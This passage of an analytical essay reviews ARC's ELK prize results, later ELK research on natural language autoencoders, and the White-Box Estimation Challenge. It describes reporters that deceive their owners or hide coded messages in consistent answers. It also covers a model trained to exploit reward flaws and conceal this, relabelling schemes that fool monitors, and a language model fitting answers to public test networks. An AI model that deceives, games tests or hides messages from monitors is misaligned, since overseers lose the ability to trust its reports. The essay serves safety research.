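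Once entrants penalised contradictions, the reporter could no longer claim both that the vault door stayed shut and that a thief walked in through it. ARC then had to find a harder counterexample, in which the reporter chooses a complete and believable story. If people would accept any of 1,024 stories as explanations of the video, the reporter can encode 10 bits of information in its choice without contradicting itself.

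The easiest stories to vary involve irrelevant facts, and the owners can stop asking about those. But when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether tampering took place. The reporter therefore has the most freedom to use an answer as code when the owners ask about tampering, which is where they most need the truth.

One winner kept revising their proposal after the contest. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* proposes making an AI write notes to itself in ordinary language as it plans, and acknowledges that hidden messages in those notes are the proposal's biggest flaw. A separate model rewrites each note in different words with the same meaning, which should destroy any code based on phrasing. The post adds a new repair, in which developers would train several AIs and make each one continue from another's notes. Two AIs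 that developed separately are unlikely to share a private code, though the post concedes that their codes would eventually converge if they trained together. It also describes a risk that an AI might lose so much detail by putting its plans into words that it became far less capable.

### Requiring the reporter to be continuous

Marks was the only listed winner in the family that required continuous answers. ARC illustrated the idea with a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera. The screen shows a film of the diamond and takes one second to go up in the first attempt. That time halves with each attempt, so by the tenth the screen goes up in about 0.002 seconds, fast enough to fit between two frames of the video.

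Almost nothing has changed in the vault between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. A penalty could detect this jump by comparing cases that look nearly identical inside the predictor. One simple version would be

$$C(r)=\frac{|r(z)-r(z')|}{\|z-z'\|},$$

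where $z$ and $z'$ are two nearby internal states of the predictor, and $r$ is the reporter's answer as a number, say 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" might move the internal state by only 0.1 but changes the true answer from 1 to 0. The direct translator then gets a penalty of 10. If the video looks the same either way, the human simulator's answer doesn't change, so it gets no penalty.

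The obvious repair requires the predictor to use a smoother description, in which the world changes gradually over time, and ARC doubted that one always exists. Even in simple physics, a tiny increase in a ball's speed can decide whether it clears a wall or bounces back, which greatly changes its position a few seconds later. ARC had also not found any definition of continuity under which the direct translator reliably did better. I think this failure was more useful than most because it turned a vague intuition about honest answers into a fairly precise mathematical question.

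### A reporter that grows with the predictor

Another family of proposals was meant to avoid the hardest step, training a reporter for a predictor that already reasons in an alien way. Developers would train a series of predictors $M_1, M_2, \ldots, M_N$, each slightly stronger than the last, with reporters $R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_N$. They would penalise the difference between $R_k$ and $R_{k+1}$ instead of the complexity of the final reporter.

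Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 100. The direct translator for the first predictor has a complexity of 10, and each new predictor adds 5. After 30 steps the direct translator has reached 160, so an ordinary complexity penalty would favour the human simulator. But at every step, the update that maintains the direct translator has a complexity of only 5, while the update that replaces it with a human simulator has a complexity close to 100. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it so.

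The counterexample is a predictor that learns a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a predictor might first track every cell and later learn to track the shapes that move across the grid. It can phase in the new method by giving it a small weight at first, but the reporter needs a whole new dictionary as soon as the method appears. If the dictionary adds 200 to the reporter's complexity and a human simulator adds 100, training favours a mixed reporter that is honest about facts stored in the old way and simulates a person for the rest.

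An entrant could answer that the predictor would need its own internal translation between cells and shapes, which the reporter could use. ARC responded by assuming that the predictor improves faster by refining the new method than by building a translation. This is plausible, but it is another assumption about how networks learn, and someone could test it on small models.

### Repairs that led nowhere new

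Some repairs were no harder for the breaker to defeat. Because a human simulator may need to read fewer of the predictor's values than a direct translator, which answers honestly, some entrants gave the reporter a fixed set of values for each question. That fails if the predictor stores facts in whatever order it notices them, because no fixed place holds the answer. Others gave the reporter a random selection, hoping that some selections would be enough for the direct translator but not for the human simulator. That fails if the human simulator needs far fewer values, because almost any selection that works for the direct translator then works for the simulator too.

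The proposals to compress the predictor's state held up better. In theory, the most efficient compression works out what a person would believe and discards everything else. But the simplest way to do this is to list every possible world, and ARC didn't know whether any shortcut was feasible in general. ARC expected that the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. Such a reporter might be quite useful in practice, but it would still fail the contest's test.

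### How similar the entries were

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that several entries contained something new to it and that most explored approaches it had also considered. Both can be true if the new material was mostly in the details. For instance, ARC already knew the idea of rewarding useful answers, but an entrant could still think of a new consistency check. ARC also admitted that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

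Sixteen of the 29 listed winning entries (55 per cent) belong to the family that rewards useful answers. Two entries picked at random from the 29 would have about a 34 per cent chance of coming from the same family. This supports the earlier warning against judging a contest by its number of entries, although three things make the figures hard to interpret.

The list covers only winners, and ARC didn't publish the size of each family. Many people proposed using AI assistants to improve the training data, but the list has no winners in that category because the original report had already dealt with it. Proposals to reward useful answers may dominate the list partly because ARC decided they deserved full prizes for requiring a harder counterexample. ARC also grouped proposals by what defeated them, so an entry about guessing internal values and another about defending physical sensors count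 as one approach. The list would show more variety if ARC had classified the proposals differently.

### Whether the rules caused the convergence

The contest's rules probably pushed entrants towards the same ideas. The Alignment Research Center told them that better data was unlikely to solve ELK and that it was most interested in penalties that depended on a model's internal structure. Everyone also had the same long report, with the same vault, two reporters and list of failed penalties, so the natural way to begin was to try to repair one of those penalties.

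The nine required features narrowed the choice further. Entrants had to assume that the direct translator could be more complex than the human simulator, take longer to run and depend on results that the predictor reached later. Without those differences to rely on, one of the few remaining advantages of honest answers was that they contain information about the predictor that the video lacks. Entrants who worked through the list carefully were therefore likely to reward information, and many did.

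The payments also encouraged caution. A surviving proposal earned $5,000 even if ARC had already thought of it, so making a modest repair to a known idea was safer than trying an unfamiliar approach that might rest on a misunderstanding of the problem. This suited a contest meant to teach people the subject. An organiser who mainly wanted variety could have paid less for repairs and more for each new family of proposals.

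Another explanation is that rewarding useful answers is what competent people think of when they consider this problem. Several researchers arrived at a closely related method years later, apparently independently, which gives this explanation some support. Both explanations may be true, and only a second contest with a looser problem statement could distinguish between them.

ARC could still learn from the convergence which counterexample to publish first next time. It could also see that more than a dozen proposals depended on one narrow question, which was how efficiently a reporter can hide messages in consistent answers that nobody can check. An organiser could run a separate contest on that question. The convergence does not show that the popular approach works, since the entrants had all learned the problem from the same document.

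### Different standards in the two halves

ARC admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It did not say which half was stricter, and it had no time to correct its mistakes. The final list includes most of the first-round winners, so the $274,000 presumably includes their $70,000. If so, the first 30 proposals earned an average of about $2,300 each and the remaining 167 about $1,200.

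Stricter judging could explain this, but early entrants may also have been better prepared, and later entrants sometimes had to deal with counterexamples that ARC had posted in the meantime. Whatever the reason, anyone deciding when to submit would have wanted to know about the difference. An organiser could check whether the judges' standards had changed by mixing a few early entries, without names or earlier decisions, into the last batch.

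### What the entrants and ARC did next

In the discussion of the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one winner who had been on the forum for about a month wrote that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

Among the other winners, John Maxwell and Abram Demski had won money from the AI Alignment Prize in 2018, and Thane Ruthenis later won $11,000 from the AI Alignment Awards. Viteri had also influenced an earlier ELK proposal, whose author asked the Alignment Research Center to give Viteri a quarter of its prize. Contests in this field draw partly on the same small group, which is another reason to expect similar ideas.

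Shortly after the results, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) guessed about a one-in-three chance of solving ELK in the worst case, and expected that within a year ARC would either make significant progress or understand why the problem was hard. ARC then moved away from the kind of training penalty that most entrants had proposed. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, its next major paper, addressed a problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK.

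The presumption of independence means treating two things as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. If each of two cameras fails once in 100 days, a first estimate is that both fail on the same day once in 10,000 days. Discovering that the cameras share a power supply would raise the estimate. Such a heuristic argument can give a reasonable answer when a proof is out of reach, but unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new information. ARC wanted to find exact rules for such arguments and apply them to neural networks.

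For ELK, the hope is to explain why the predictor normally expects the camera to show a diamond, and then check whether the same explanation applies to a new plan. If the diamond appears on camera for a different reason, the owners should be suspicious even if they can't identify that reason. This avoids the need to train an honest reporter, but it requires a good way of explaining a network's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a network, with formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification. ARC has not traced this change of direction to any contest entry.

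### ELK research in 2025 and 2026

The problem statement has had a clearer influence than the entries. The research group EleutherAI started an ELK project based on the problem in the report by Christiano and colleagues. Newer papers also cite that report and use its vocabulary, but they usually study existing language models and don't require a method to work in every imaginable case.

One approach is to train a reporter directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each question contains placeholders, and the researchers add the other model's activations to the oracle's own internal values at those positions. The training questions have known answers, as in ARC's first failed strategy, so good results on them don't rule out mistakes elsewhere. *When Activation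 Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports, for example, that further training on the activations of a model with a secret word can leave an oracle with a blind spot for particular concepts instead of making it a better specialist.

*MechELK* (2026) changes the model's activations instead of training a separate reporter. It looks for a direction $v$ associated with the hidden knowledge and adds $\lambda v$ to the activations while the model is answering. The researchers choose the $\lambda$ that produces the most correct answers to a small set of questions. They therefore need to know what the model knows about those questions, and can only hope that the same $\lambda$ works on questions where they lack that knowledge.

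*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, 2025) released a public benchmark for getting models to reveal secrets. Tools that examined the models' internals helped an AI auditor, but less than the simpler method of writing the beginning of a response and letting the model complete it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) resembles another group of contest entries. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, labels the quality each time, and then asks the model to behave as it would for an ideal evaluator. Several entrants had suggested training on a series of progressively better judges, each with a number. ARC objected that the model would learn to imitate whatever process had produced the labels, and might behave badly when given a number that the process could never have produced. The same objection applies to the label for an ideal evaluator, though the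 method may still help with evaluators that people can build.

### The most popular idea, built in practice

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) is the work closest to the most common ELK proposal. It trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first model received more reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. The main difference from the contest entries is that the first model writes a free-form description instead of answering the owners' questions.

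The resulting descriptions let the second model recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. They also helped AI auditors investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors could find the cause without seeing the model's training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the hidden messages that ARC had worried about. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and found that the reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the descriptions had contained a code based on exact wording, the reconstructions should have got much worse. Some early runs had produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, but this stopped when the researchers first trained the models on ordinary summaries. They think hidden codes would probably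 appear if training went on long enough.

The paper does not credit the contest. Its acknowledgements mention a similar design that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed independently in 2023, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* credits Slava Chalnev and the Anthropic team with inventing the method independently. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's authors, appears to have won the $20,000 ELK prize, but his entry was about continuity. The method was invented independently at least three times, so it would probably have appeared at about the same time without ARC's contest.

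*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that good reconstruction can't guarantee true descriptions. Suppose the model that describes an activation always swaps the words "safe" and "stolen", and the model that rebuilds the activation from the description swaps them back. The reconstruction is just as good, but a person reading the description believes the opposite of the truth. The same argument applies to any consistent relabelling, so no reconstruction score can rule one out.

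Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions helped a monitor choose between a true account of a conversation and false accounts that differed in one or two details. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched evidence and 100 is a perfect ranking, an AI judge reading the descriptions scored 12 for one model and about 25 for another. It scored 92 to 100 when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions usually had the right subject but were unreliable about details, and training had not rewarded them for ruling out false accounts that were nearly right. Private codes did not explain the low scores.

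In another test, Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without it to find out whether the hint had caused the answer. This test was closer to ELK because the cause couldn't be determined from the conversation alone. A simple statistical test could recover it from the activations, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint.

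## Scoring entries by a number

ARC had to judge whether each ELK entry needed a new counterexample. Its later contests had questions with exact answers. In 2023 it offered money for an algorithm or a proof, and in 2026 it started a contest in which a program scores every entry.

### The matrix completion prizes

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions about square tables of numbers with many entries missing. Such a table might record how much each value inside a neural network varies and how strongly each pair of values varies together. The known entries limit what the missing ones can be. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Otherwise, some combination of the three would have a negative variance, which is impossible. Mathematicians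 call a table positive semidefinite if no combination has a negative variance.

The first question was whether a computer can tell if the gaps in a table with $n$ rows and $m$ known entries can be validly filled, in time roughly proportional to $nm$. With a million rows and ten million known entries, $nm$ is $10^{13}$, whereas multiplying two full tables of that size in the ordinary way takes about $10^{18}$ steps. The second was whether a similarly fast algorithm can find a valid table when the known entries come from multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. ARC would also pay for a proof that no such algorithm exists, even if the proof relied on a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

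ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It didn't expect many wrong answers, and warned that it might apply a higher standard if it received more than five.

Nobody solved either problem. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, ARC gave $500 to Elad Hazan for solving a related problem, $500 to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for an analysis they had posted as a comment, and $500 to Shalev Ben-David for connecting the question to another known quantity. Before the contest closed, ARC had updated *Prizes for matrix completion problems* to advise people not to start work, because it had come to suspect that the first problem had no solution in the form it wanted.

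After spending $1,500, ARC concluded that it probably hadn't overlooked a simple answer. The lack of solutions was weak evidence on its own, since perhaps few experts had tried, but a separate proof by ARC's Eric Neyman supported the same conclusion. ARC had wanted a method of estimating variances that could never imply a negative variance for any combination of values. It now planned to give up that goal and require this only for a particular combination, after someone had supplied a proof for that combination.

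### Why ARC wants to estimate averages

A bounty for a proof pays nothing for partial progress unless the organiser chooses to reward it. The White-Box Estimation Challenge scores entries by a number, so every small improvement counts. ARC runs it with AIcrowd, a company that hosts technical contests.

Entrants estimate the average output of a neural network. This matters for safety because a probability is also an average. Suppose a detector outputs 1 when a model does something catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output over all the inputs the model might receive is the probability of catastrophe. Testers can estimate it by running the model many times, but they will probably miss very rare failures.

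The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing the inside of a model could help. Suppose the detector gives 1 only when three conditions all hold, the conditions are independent, and each has a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

Estimating this from the output alone would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each from about a million runs and multiply the results. Real networks are unlikely to have such a simple structure. ARC expects the explanations to be far too complex for people to read, so it wants an algorithm that can use them.

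ARC loosely calls a method mechanistic if it works out an average from the structure of the network. Suppose a program gives 0 or 1 for each of $2^{100}$ possible inputs, and a simple analysis suggests that the average is about 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method estimates the average as 1. Without an explanation of why the program keeps giving 1, a mechanistic method estimates it as $100/2^{100}$, because the 100 results don't change its estimate for the other inputs. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but it makes sense for an AI that might behave well on every test and badly somewhere else.

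The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that, given a good explanation of a network, a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that this is a bold idea. The conjecture implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. If it is right, ARC hopes to track the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

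### What entrants have to do

The networks in the contest are multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, one of the simplest types of neural network. Each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero:

$$h^{(0)}=X,\qquad h^{(\ell)}=\max\left(0,\;W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell-1)}\right).$$

The input $X$ is a list of $n$ random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $W^{(\ell)}$ contains the $n^2$ weights of layer $\ell$. AIcrowd also draws the weights at random. An entrant's program receives all the weights and must estimate the average of each of the $n$ values in the last layer over all possible inputs.

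The program can calculate the answer exactly for the first layer. A neuron with weights 3 and 4 receives a bell-curve value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. After negative values become zero, the average is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 1.99$. The next layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent.

AIcrowd measures accuracy by mean squared error,

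$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the program's estimate for neuron $i$ and $y_i$ is a reference value that AIcrowd gets by running the network an enormous number of times. If two neurons have averages of 0.50 and 0.80 and the program estimates 0.51 and 0.78, the mean squared error is $(0.0001+0.0004)/2=0.00025$.

The obvious method is to run the network on $N$ random inputs and average the results. If a single run has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

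$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

With ten times as many runs, the squared error falls tenfold, but the typical error falls only about threefold.

In the first prize round, Phase 1, a run took about $2\times256^2\times32\approx4.2$ million arithmetic operations, and a program could use 272 billion per network, enough for about 65,000 runs. One participant estimated that $\sigma^2$ was about 0.0405, which gives an expected error of $0.0405/65{,}000\approx6.2\times10^{-7}$. The sampling comparison in AIcrowd's scoring program had an error of $6.47\times10^{-7}$, so a cleverer method had to beat roughly this error.

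### How the Phase 1 score works

The Phase 1 score for each network is

$$\text{score}=\text{MSE}\times\max\left(0.1,\;\frac{\text{compute used}}{\text{budget}}\right),$$

and lower is better. AIcrowd averages the scores over many networks. The minimum of 0.1 stops a program from getting a very good score by making a crude guess with almost no computing.

skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, describes an entry with an error of $2.416\times10^{-7}$ that used 64.19 per cent of its budget. Its score was

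$$2.416\times10^{-7}\times0.6419\approx1.55\times10^{-7}.$$

If the program had achieved the same error with 5 per cent of the budget, the multiplier would have been 0.1 and the score about $2.4\times10^{-8}$.

The score has an odd effect on plain sampling. If a run costs $c$ and the budget is $B$, then a program that uses between a tenth of the budget and all of it gets

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\times\frac{cN}{B}=\frac{\sigma^2c}{B}.$$

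The number of runs, $N$, cancels, so an entry scores as well with 6,500 runs as with 65,000. To improve the score, the entrant has to reduce either the variance of each run or the compute it uses. Reducing compute turned out to matter a lot.

### Three rounds with different networks

The contest started with a practice round in May 2026, followed by two prize rounds. The budgets grew with the size of the networks, so they always allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs.

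| Round | Width and depth | Operations allowed per network | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 wide, 8 layers | 68 billion | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 wide, 32 layers | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the three best scores in Phase 1 earn $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000, and the best algorithmic contribution earns $10,000. Phase 2 doubles each prize. Entrants for the algorithmic prize must describe their method well enough for others to reproduce it.

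ARC expected the best methods to avoid sampling. Its own method, cumulant propagation, calculates an approximate distribution for the values in each layer and uses it to calculate the distribution for the next layer. The simplest version tracks only averages and how pairs of values vary together. More elaborate versions also track higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. In a wide network these departures are small because every neuron adds up many small contributions.

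Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling on networks 256 wide, by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. At eight layers, their most elaborate version started to do worse than sampling. The warm-up also used eight layers, and its leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's method with a learned network added. ARC then made the networks four times deeper, hoping to encourage ideas beyond its own method.

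Instead, sampling methods did best in Phase 1. In *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that methods that tracked only averages and pairwise relationships got stuck at an error of about $9\times10^{-7}$, worse than plain sampling, however much computing they used. The small error in each layer's averages neither faded nor grew as it passed through the network, so the errors accumulated over 32 layers.

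ARC could have seen some of this coming. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method, as a fraction of the variance $\sigma^2$, is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the width, $K$ is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks and $c_K$ is an unknown constant. For illustration, set $K=3$ and $c_K=1$. In Phase 1, $L/n$ is $1/8$, so the limit is about $2\times10^{-3}$. Sampling with 65,000 runs has an error of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ on the same scale and wins easily. With 16 layers and a width of 1,024, $L/n$ is $1/64$ and the limit drops to about $4\times10^{-6}$, so ARC's method wins.

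ARC made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that sampling had done best in Phase 1 and that the new shape would make cumulant methods more competitive. It adds that 16 layers should still make depth a real challenge.

The change makes sense for a funder that wants better cumulant methods, but it makes a Phase 2 win by such a method less impressive. ARC had already proved that for any fixed depth its method beats sampling once the network is wide enough. A participant also compared the two approaches on many network shapes, using the same small amount of computing for each. They were about equal on the Phase 1 shape, while at a width of 1,024 the analytical method stayed ahead until at least 48 layers. The contest allows much more computing than this comparison did, which favours sampling because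 a sampling program can always use the extra computing to reduce its error. A cumulant method that wins Phase 2 by a wide margin would still be useful progress, but a narrow win might be due more to the choice of network than to a new idea.

### A good score without studying the network

skye_nygaard's entry shows how someone could do well in a white-box contest while making little use of the weights. The program calculates the first layer's averages directly from the weights, as in the example with 3 and 4. For the final layer, it runs the network on 66,048 inputs that the entrant chose in advance and uses for every network.

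These inputs work better than random ones because they are very evenly spread. Doubling an input to one of these networks doubles the output, so the program can account for the length of the input exactly and only has to average over directions. For every direction $x$, it also uses the opposite direction $-x$. Any part of the output that changes sign between the two then cancels exactly, whereas with random inputs it would cancel only approximately. The average over the full set is also exactly right for any polynomial of degree five or less. On the entrant's test networks, switching to these inputs improved the score by a factor of 1.53 over the previous version, which used a more random selection.

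The next improvement came from doing the same calculation with fewer multiplications. Most of the computing consists of multiplying tables of numbers. An old shortcut splits each table into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Applying it five times reduces the count from $8^5=32{,}768$ to $7^5=16{,}807$. The program's error stayed the same, but its use of the budget fell from 98.9 to 64.3 per cent, which improved its score by a factor of 1.54. The shortcut improved the score as much as a much better choice of inputs did, but it doesn't help ARC understand why a network behaves as it does.

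The program also returned zeros for every layer between the first and the last, because only the last layer affected the score. skye_nygaard acknowledges that the entry estimates the whole network poorly.

Several other entrants used the weights to reduce the computation needed for sampling or to make it more accurate. Some programs identified neurons that almost always output zero and skipped the calculations that depended on them. Team Puffi analysed the first part of the network mathematically, compared the result with the sampled averages, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the error by 17.6 per cent. ARC had hoped that reasoning from the weights would replace sampling, but for networks this deep it worked better as a supplement to sampling.

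Team Puffi also submitted a method that uses no sampling. It tracked the most important fourth-order effects in a compressed form, and at 32 layers its error was 77 per cent lower than ARC's third-order method. It also beat the full fourth-order method with about one two-hundredth of the compute. But its score of $1.65\times10^{-6}$ was about 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry, and it was about eight times less accurate than the best fixed set of inputs. I think this is the most valuable Phase 1 result for ARC's purposes, but a prize based only on scores would not have rewarded it. The separate prize for algorithmic ideas, which the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leave to ARC's discretion, is meant for this kind of work.

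The contest also led to some theory about sampling. One entrant proved that for an idealised version of the Phase 1 networks, no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs with non-negative weights can improve on the most popular set by more than about 0.02 per cent. Further progress must therefore come from arithmetic that takes less compute, negative weights or methods that adapt to the particular network. Another entrant divided the inputs into 129 groups and gave each group its own weight in the average. Weights chosen with knowledge of the answers removed about 96 per cent of the error, while the best weights the entrant could work out without the answers removed about 1 per cent. Weights that remove most of the error therefore exist, but nobody has published a way to find them by examining the network, which is close to the problem ARC wanted people to solve.

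### Gaming the meter

A prize awarded by score depends on every part of the scoring system, including the tool that counts operations. The Alignment Research Center warned from the beginning that programs could game this tool, and made entrants responsible for ensuring that theirs didn't. This was a particular concern because many entrants used language models to write their code. skye_nygaard says that models wrote most of the entry's code, and another participant reported catching a model fitting its answers to the public test networks.

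In Phase 1, a program could do some of its computing outside the counting tool, and AIcrowd converted the extra time into an addition to the program's count. One participant found that the tool also undercounted a certain operation, which roughly doubled the effective compute limit. The participant told AIcrowd, explained that their best public score depended on the error, and did not choose that entry for the final ranking.

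For Phase 2, AIcrowd required all computing to go through the counting tool. Programs got only 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping, and teams could submit 10 entries a day instead of 50. AIcrowd automatically checked entries for violations, and AI agents and then people reviewed anything suspicious. It also asked entrants to report errors in the tool's counts instead of exploiting them.

The two best public scores in Phase 1 were $9.5\times10^{-11}$ and $1.5\times10^{-9}$, far better than any published method could explain. Both disappeared when AIcrowd recalculated the scores in August. jamesrahenry found no public explanation, so it would be wrong to assume that the entrants cheated. At such accuracy the score was becoming less reliable anyway, because AIcrowd's reference values also come from sampling. Participants estimated the squared error of those values at between $6\times10^{-11}$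 and $2\times10^{-10}$. A program whose score gets close to this range may be matching the random errors in the reference values as well as the true averages.

After the recalculation, the best public score was $1.8\times10^{-8}$, more than eight times better than skye_nygaard's. By 18 August, nobody had published an explanation of how that entry worked either.

The prizes depend on a final test rather than the public ranking. AIcrowd reruns each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody has seen, so a program that has memorised the public networks gains nothing. This protection is important because one entrant had found that the public networks were unlikely to be a random selection from the larger published set.

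Results were originally due by 1 October 2026, but AIcrowd later moved the Phase 2 deadline to 17 October and the announcement of winners to 15 November. A search up to 5 December found no published results for either phase, so it is still unclear which Phase 1 scores held up on new networks and whether cumulant methods beat sampling in Phase 2.

### Random networks and trained ones

Dangerous behaviour, such as a network deceiving its owners, would come from structure that training adds. A method could estimate the average output of random networks perfectly and still miss that structure completely, so several readers of ARC's announcement wanted a contest on trained networks.

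In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Such a proof establishes a statement for the number 1, then shows that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the first case. The second part would update the estimate after each small step of training, perhaps using "advice" that identifies which departures from a bell curve have become important. ARC expects this to be much harder than the first part and doesn't yet have a method for it.

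ARC also argues that a trained network still contains all the mess of a random one, with more structure on top. Researchers who study trained networks often explain part of a behaviour and then have to attribute the rest to many small, messy effects. If they could first account for the mess in a random network, they could tell whether they were also explaining the structure that training added. If even random networks prove too difficult, ARC wants to find out early and give up on the project.

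There is also a practical reason to use random weights. If AIcrowd published a recipe for producing trained networks, entrants could train thousands of them, measure the averages and fit a model to predict the answers. That could win the contest without understanding how the networks work. Random weights make this harder, though some Phase 1 entrants still improved their results with learned corrections.

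ARC has a good case for starting with random networks, but little evidence so far that the methods will work on trained ones. In the most relevant test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the small network stopped being random, which is the problem the second part of the plan has to solve.

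The evidence on rare events is better. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it gave 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 ordinary runs. With that many runs, sampling becomes worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. However, the networks were still random, and the rare event was only an unusually large number. The Phase 1 and Phase 2 scores do not test the ability to estimate rare events, because they measure errors in ordinary averages. An organiser who cares mainly about rare failures could score entries on rare events directly, but reliable reference values would need far more runs.

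### When beating sampling isn't enough

ARC had also hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a criterion a computer could check. It conjectured that there is always a mechanistic method that does strictly better than sampling. If so, researchers might have found mechanistic methods just by searching for any method that beat sampling by the required amount.

The test it chose was cumulative squared error, which adds up the squared errors as the amount of computing increases. For sampling with $\sigma^2=1$, the sum is

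$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\cdots,$$

which grows without limit, though slowly. It reaches about 14 after a million terms and 21 after a billion. A method whose error falls like $1/N^2$ has a sum that never exceeds 1.65. ARC wanted methods with a finite sum, and found them for several problems.

On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample that disproved one version of the conjecture and made the main version very likely false. ARC checked the counterexample with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The counterexample does not disprove the weaker claim that mechanistic methods can always match sampling, and ARC considers it only a small setback for its wider plans.

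Even if the conjecture had been true, a formal test based on accuracy couldn't show whether a program beat random sampling by understanding the network or just by choosing better samples. The contest had already exposed this problem. Hilton and colleagues point out that carefully spread inputs often beat random sampling by the required amount, and nobody would call that method mechanistic. skye_nygaard's 66,048 fixed inputs are a similar case.

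ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers this a strategic mistake. It thinks it should have expected that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a precisely stated problem. It has since put more effort into writing, conceptual work and preparing to use more capable AI. The same reasoning applies to how organisers should spend prize money. An AI may be able to work cheaply on a question that is precise enough for a program to score the answers, so human effort may be more valuable in choosing the question and checking whether a high score means what the organiser hoped.

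## Checking a claimed solution in mathematics

Mathematicians have offered prizes for precisely stated problems for more than a century. They agree on what counts as a proof far more than alignment researchers agree on what counts as a good proposal, but checking claimed solutions has still been slow and expensive. Computers can now check the steps of many proofs, but people still have to decide whether a proof establishes the claimed result.

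### Thousands of wrong proofs

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. On 27 June 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences offered 100,000 marks for a proof, using money from Paul Wolfskehl's will. The University of St Andrews' *27th June* puts the prize's original value at about a million pounds in today's money. The academy received 621 attempted proofs in the first year and thousands in all.

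Edmund Landau, who headed the mathematics department at Göttingen from 1909 to 1934, had to deal with dozens of confused proofs a month. According to Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (1997), he printed hundreds of cards to notify authors that their first mistake invalidated the proof, with blanks for the page and line where it occurred. He handed each manuscript to a student, who filled in the blanks.

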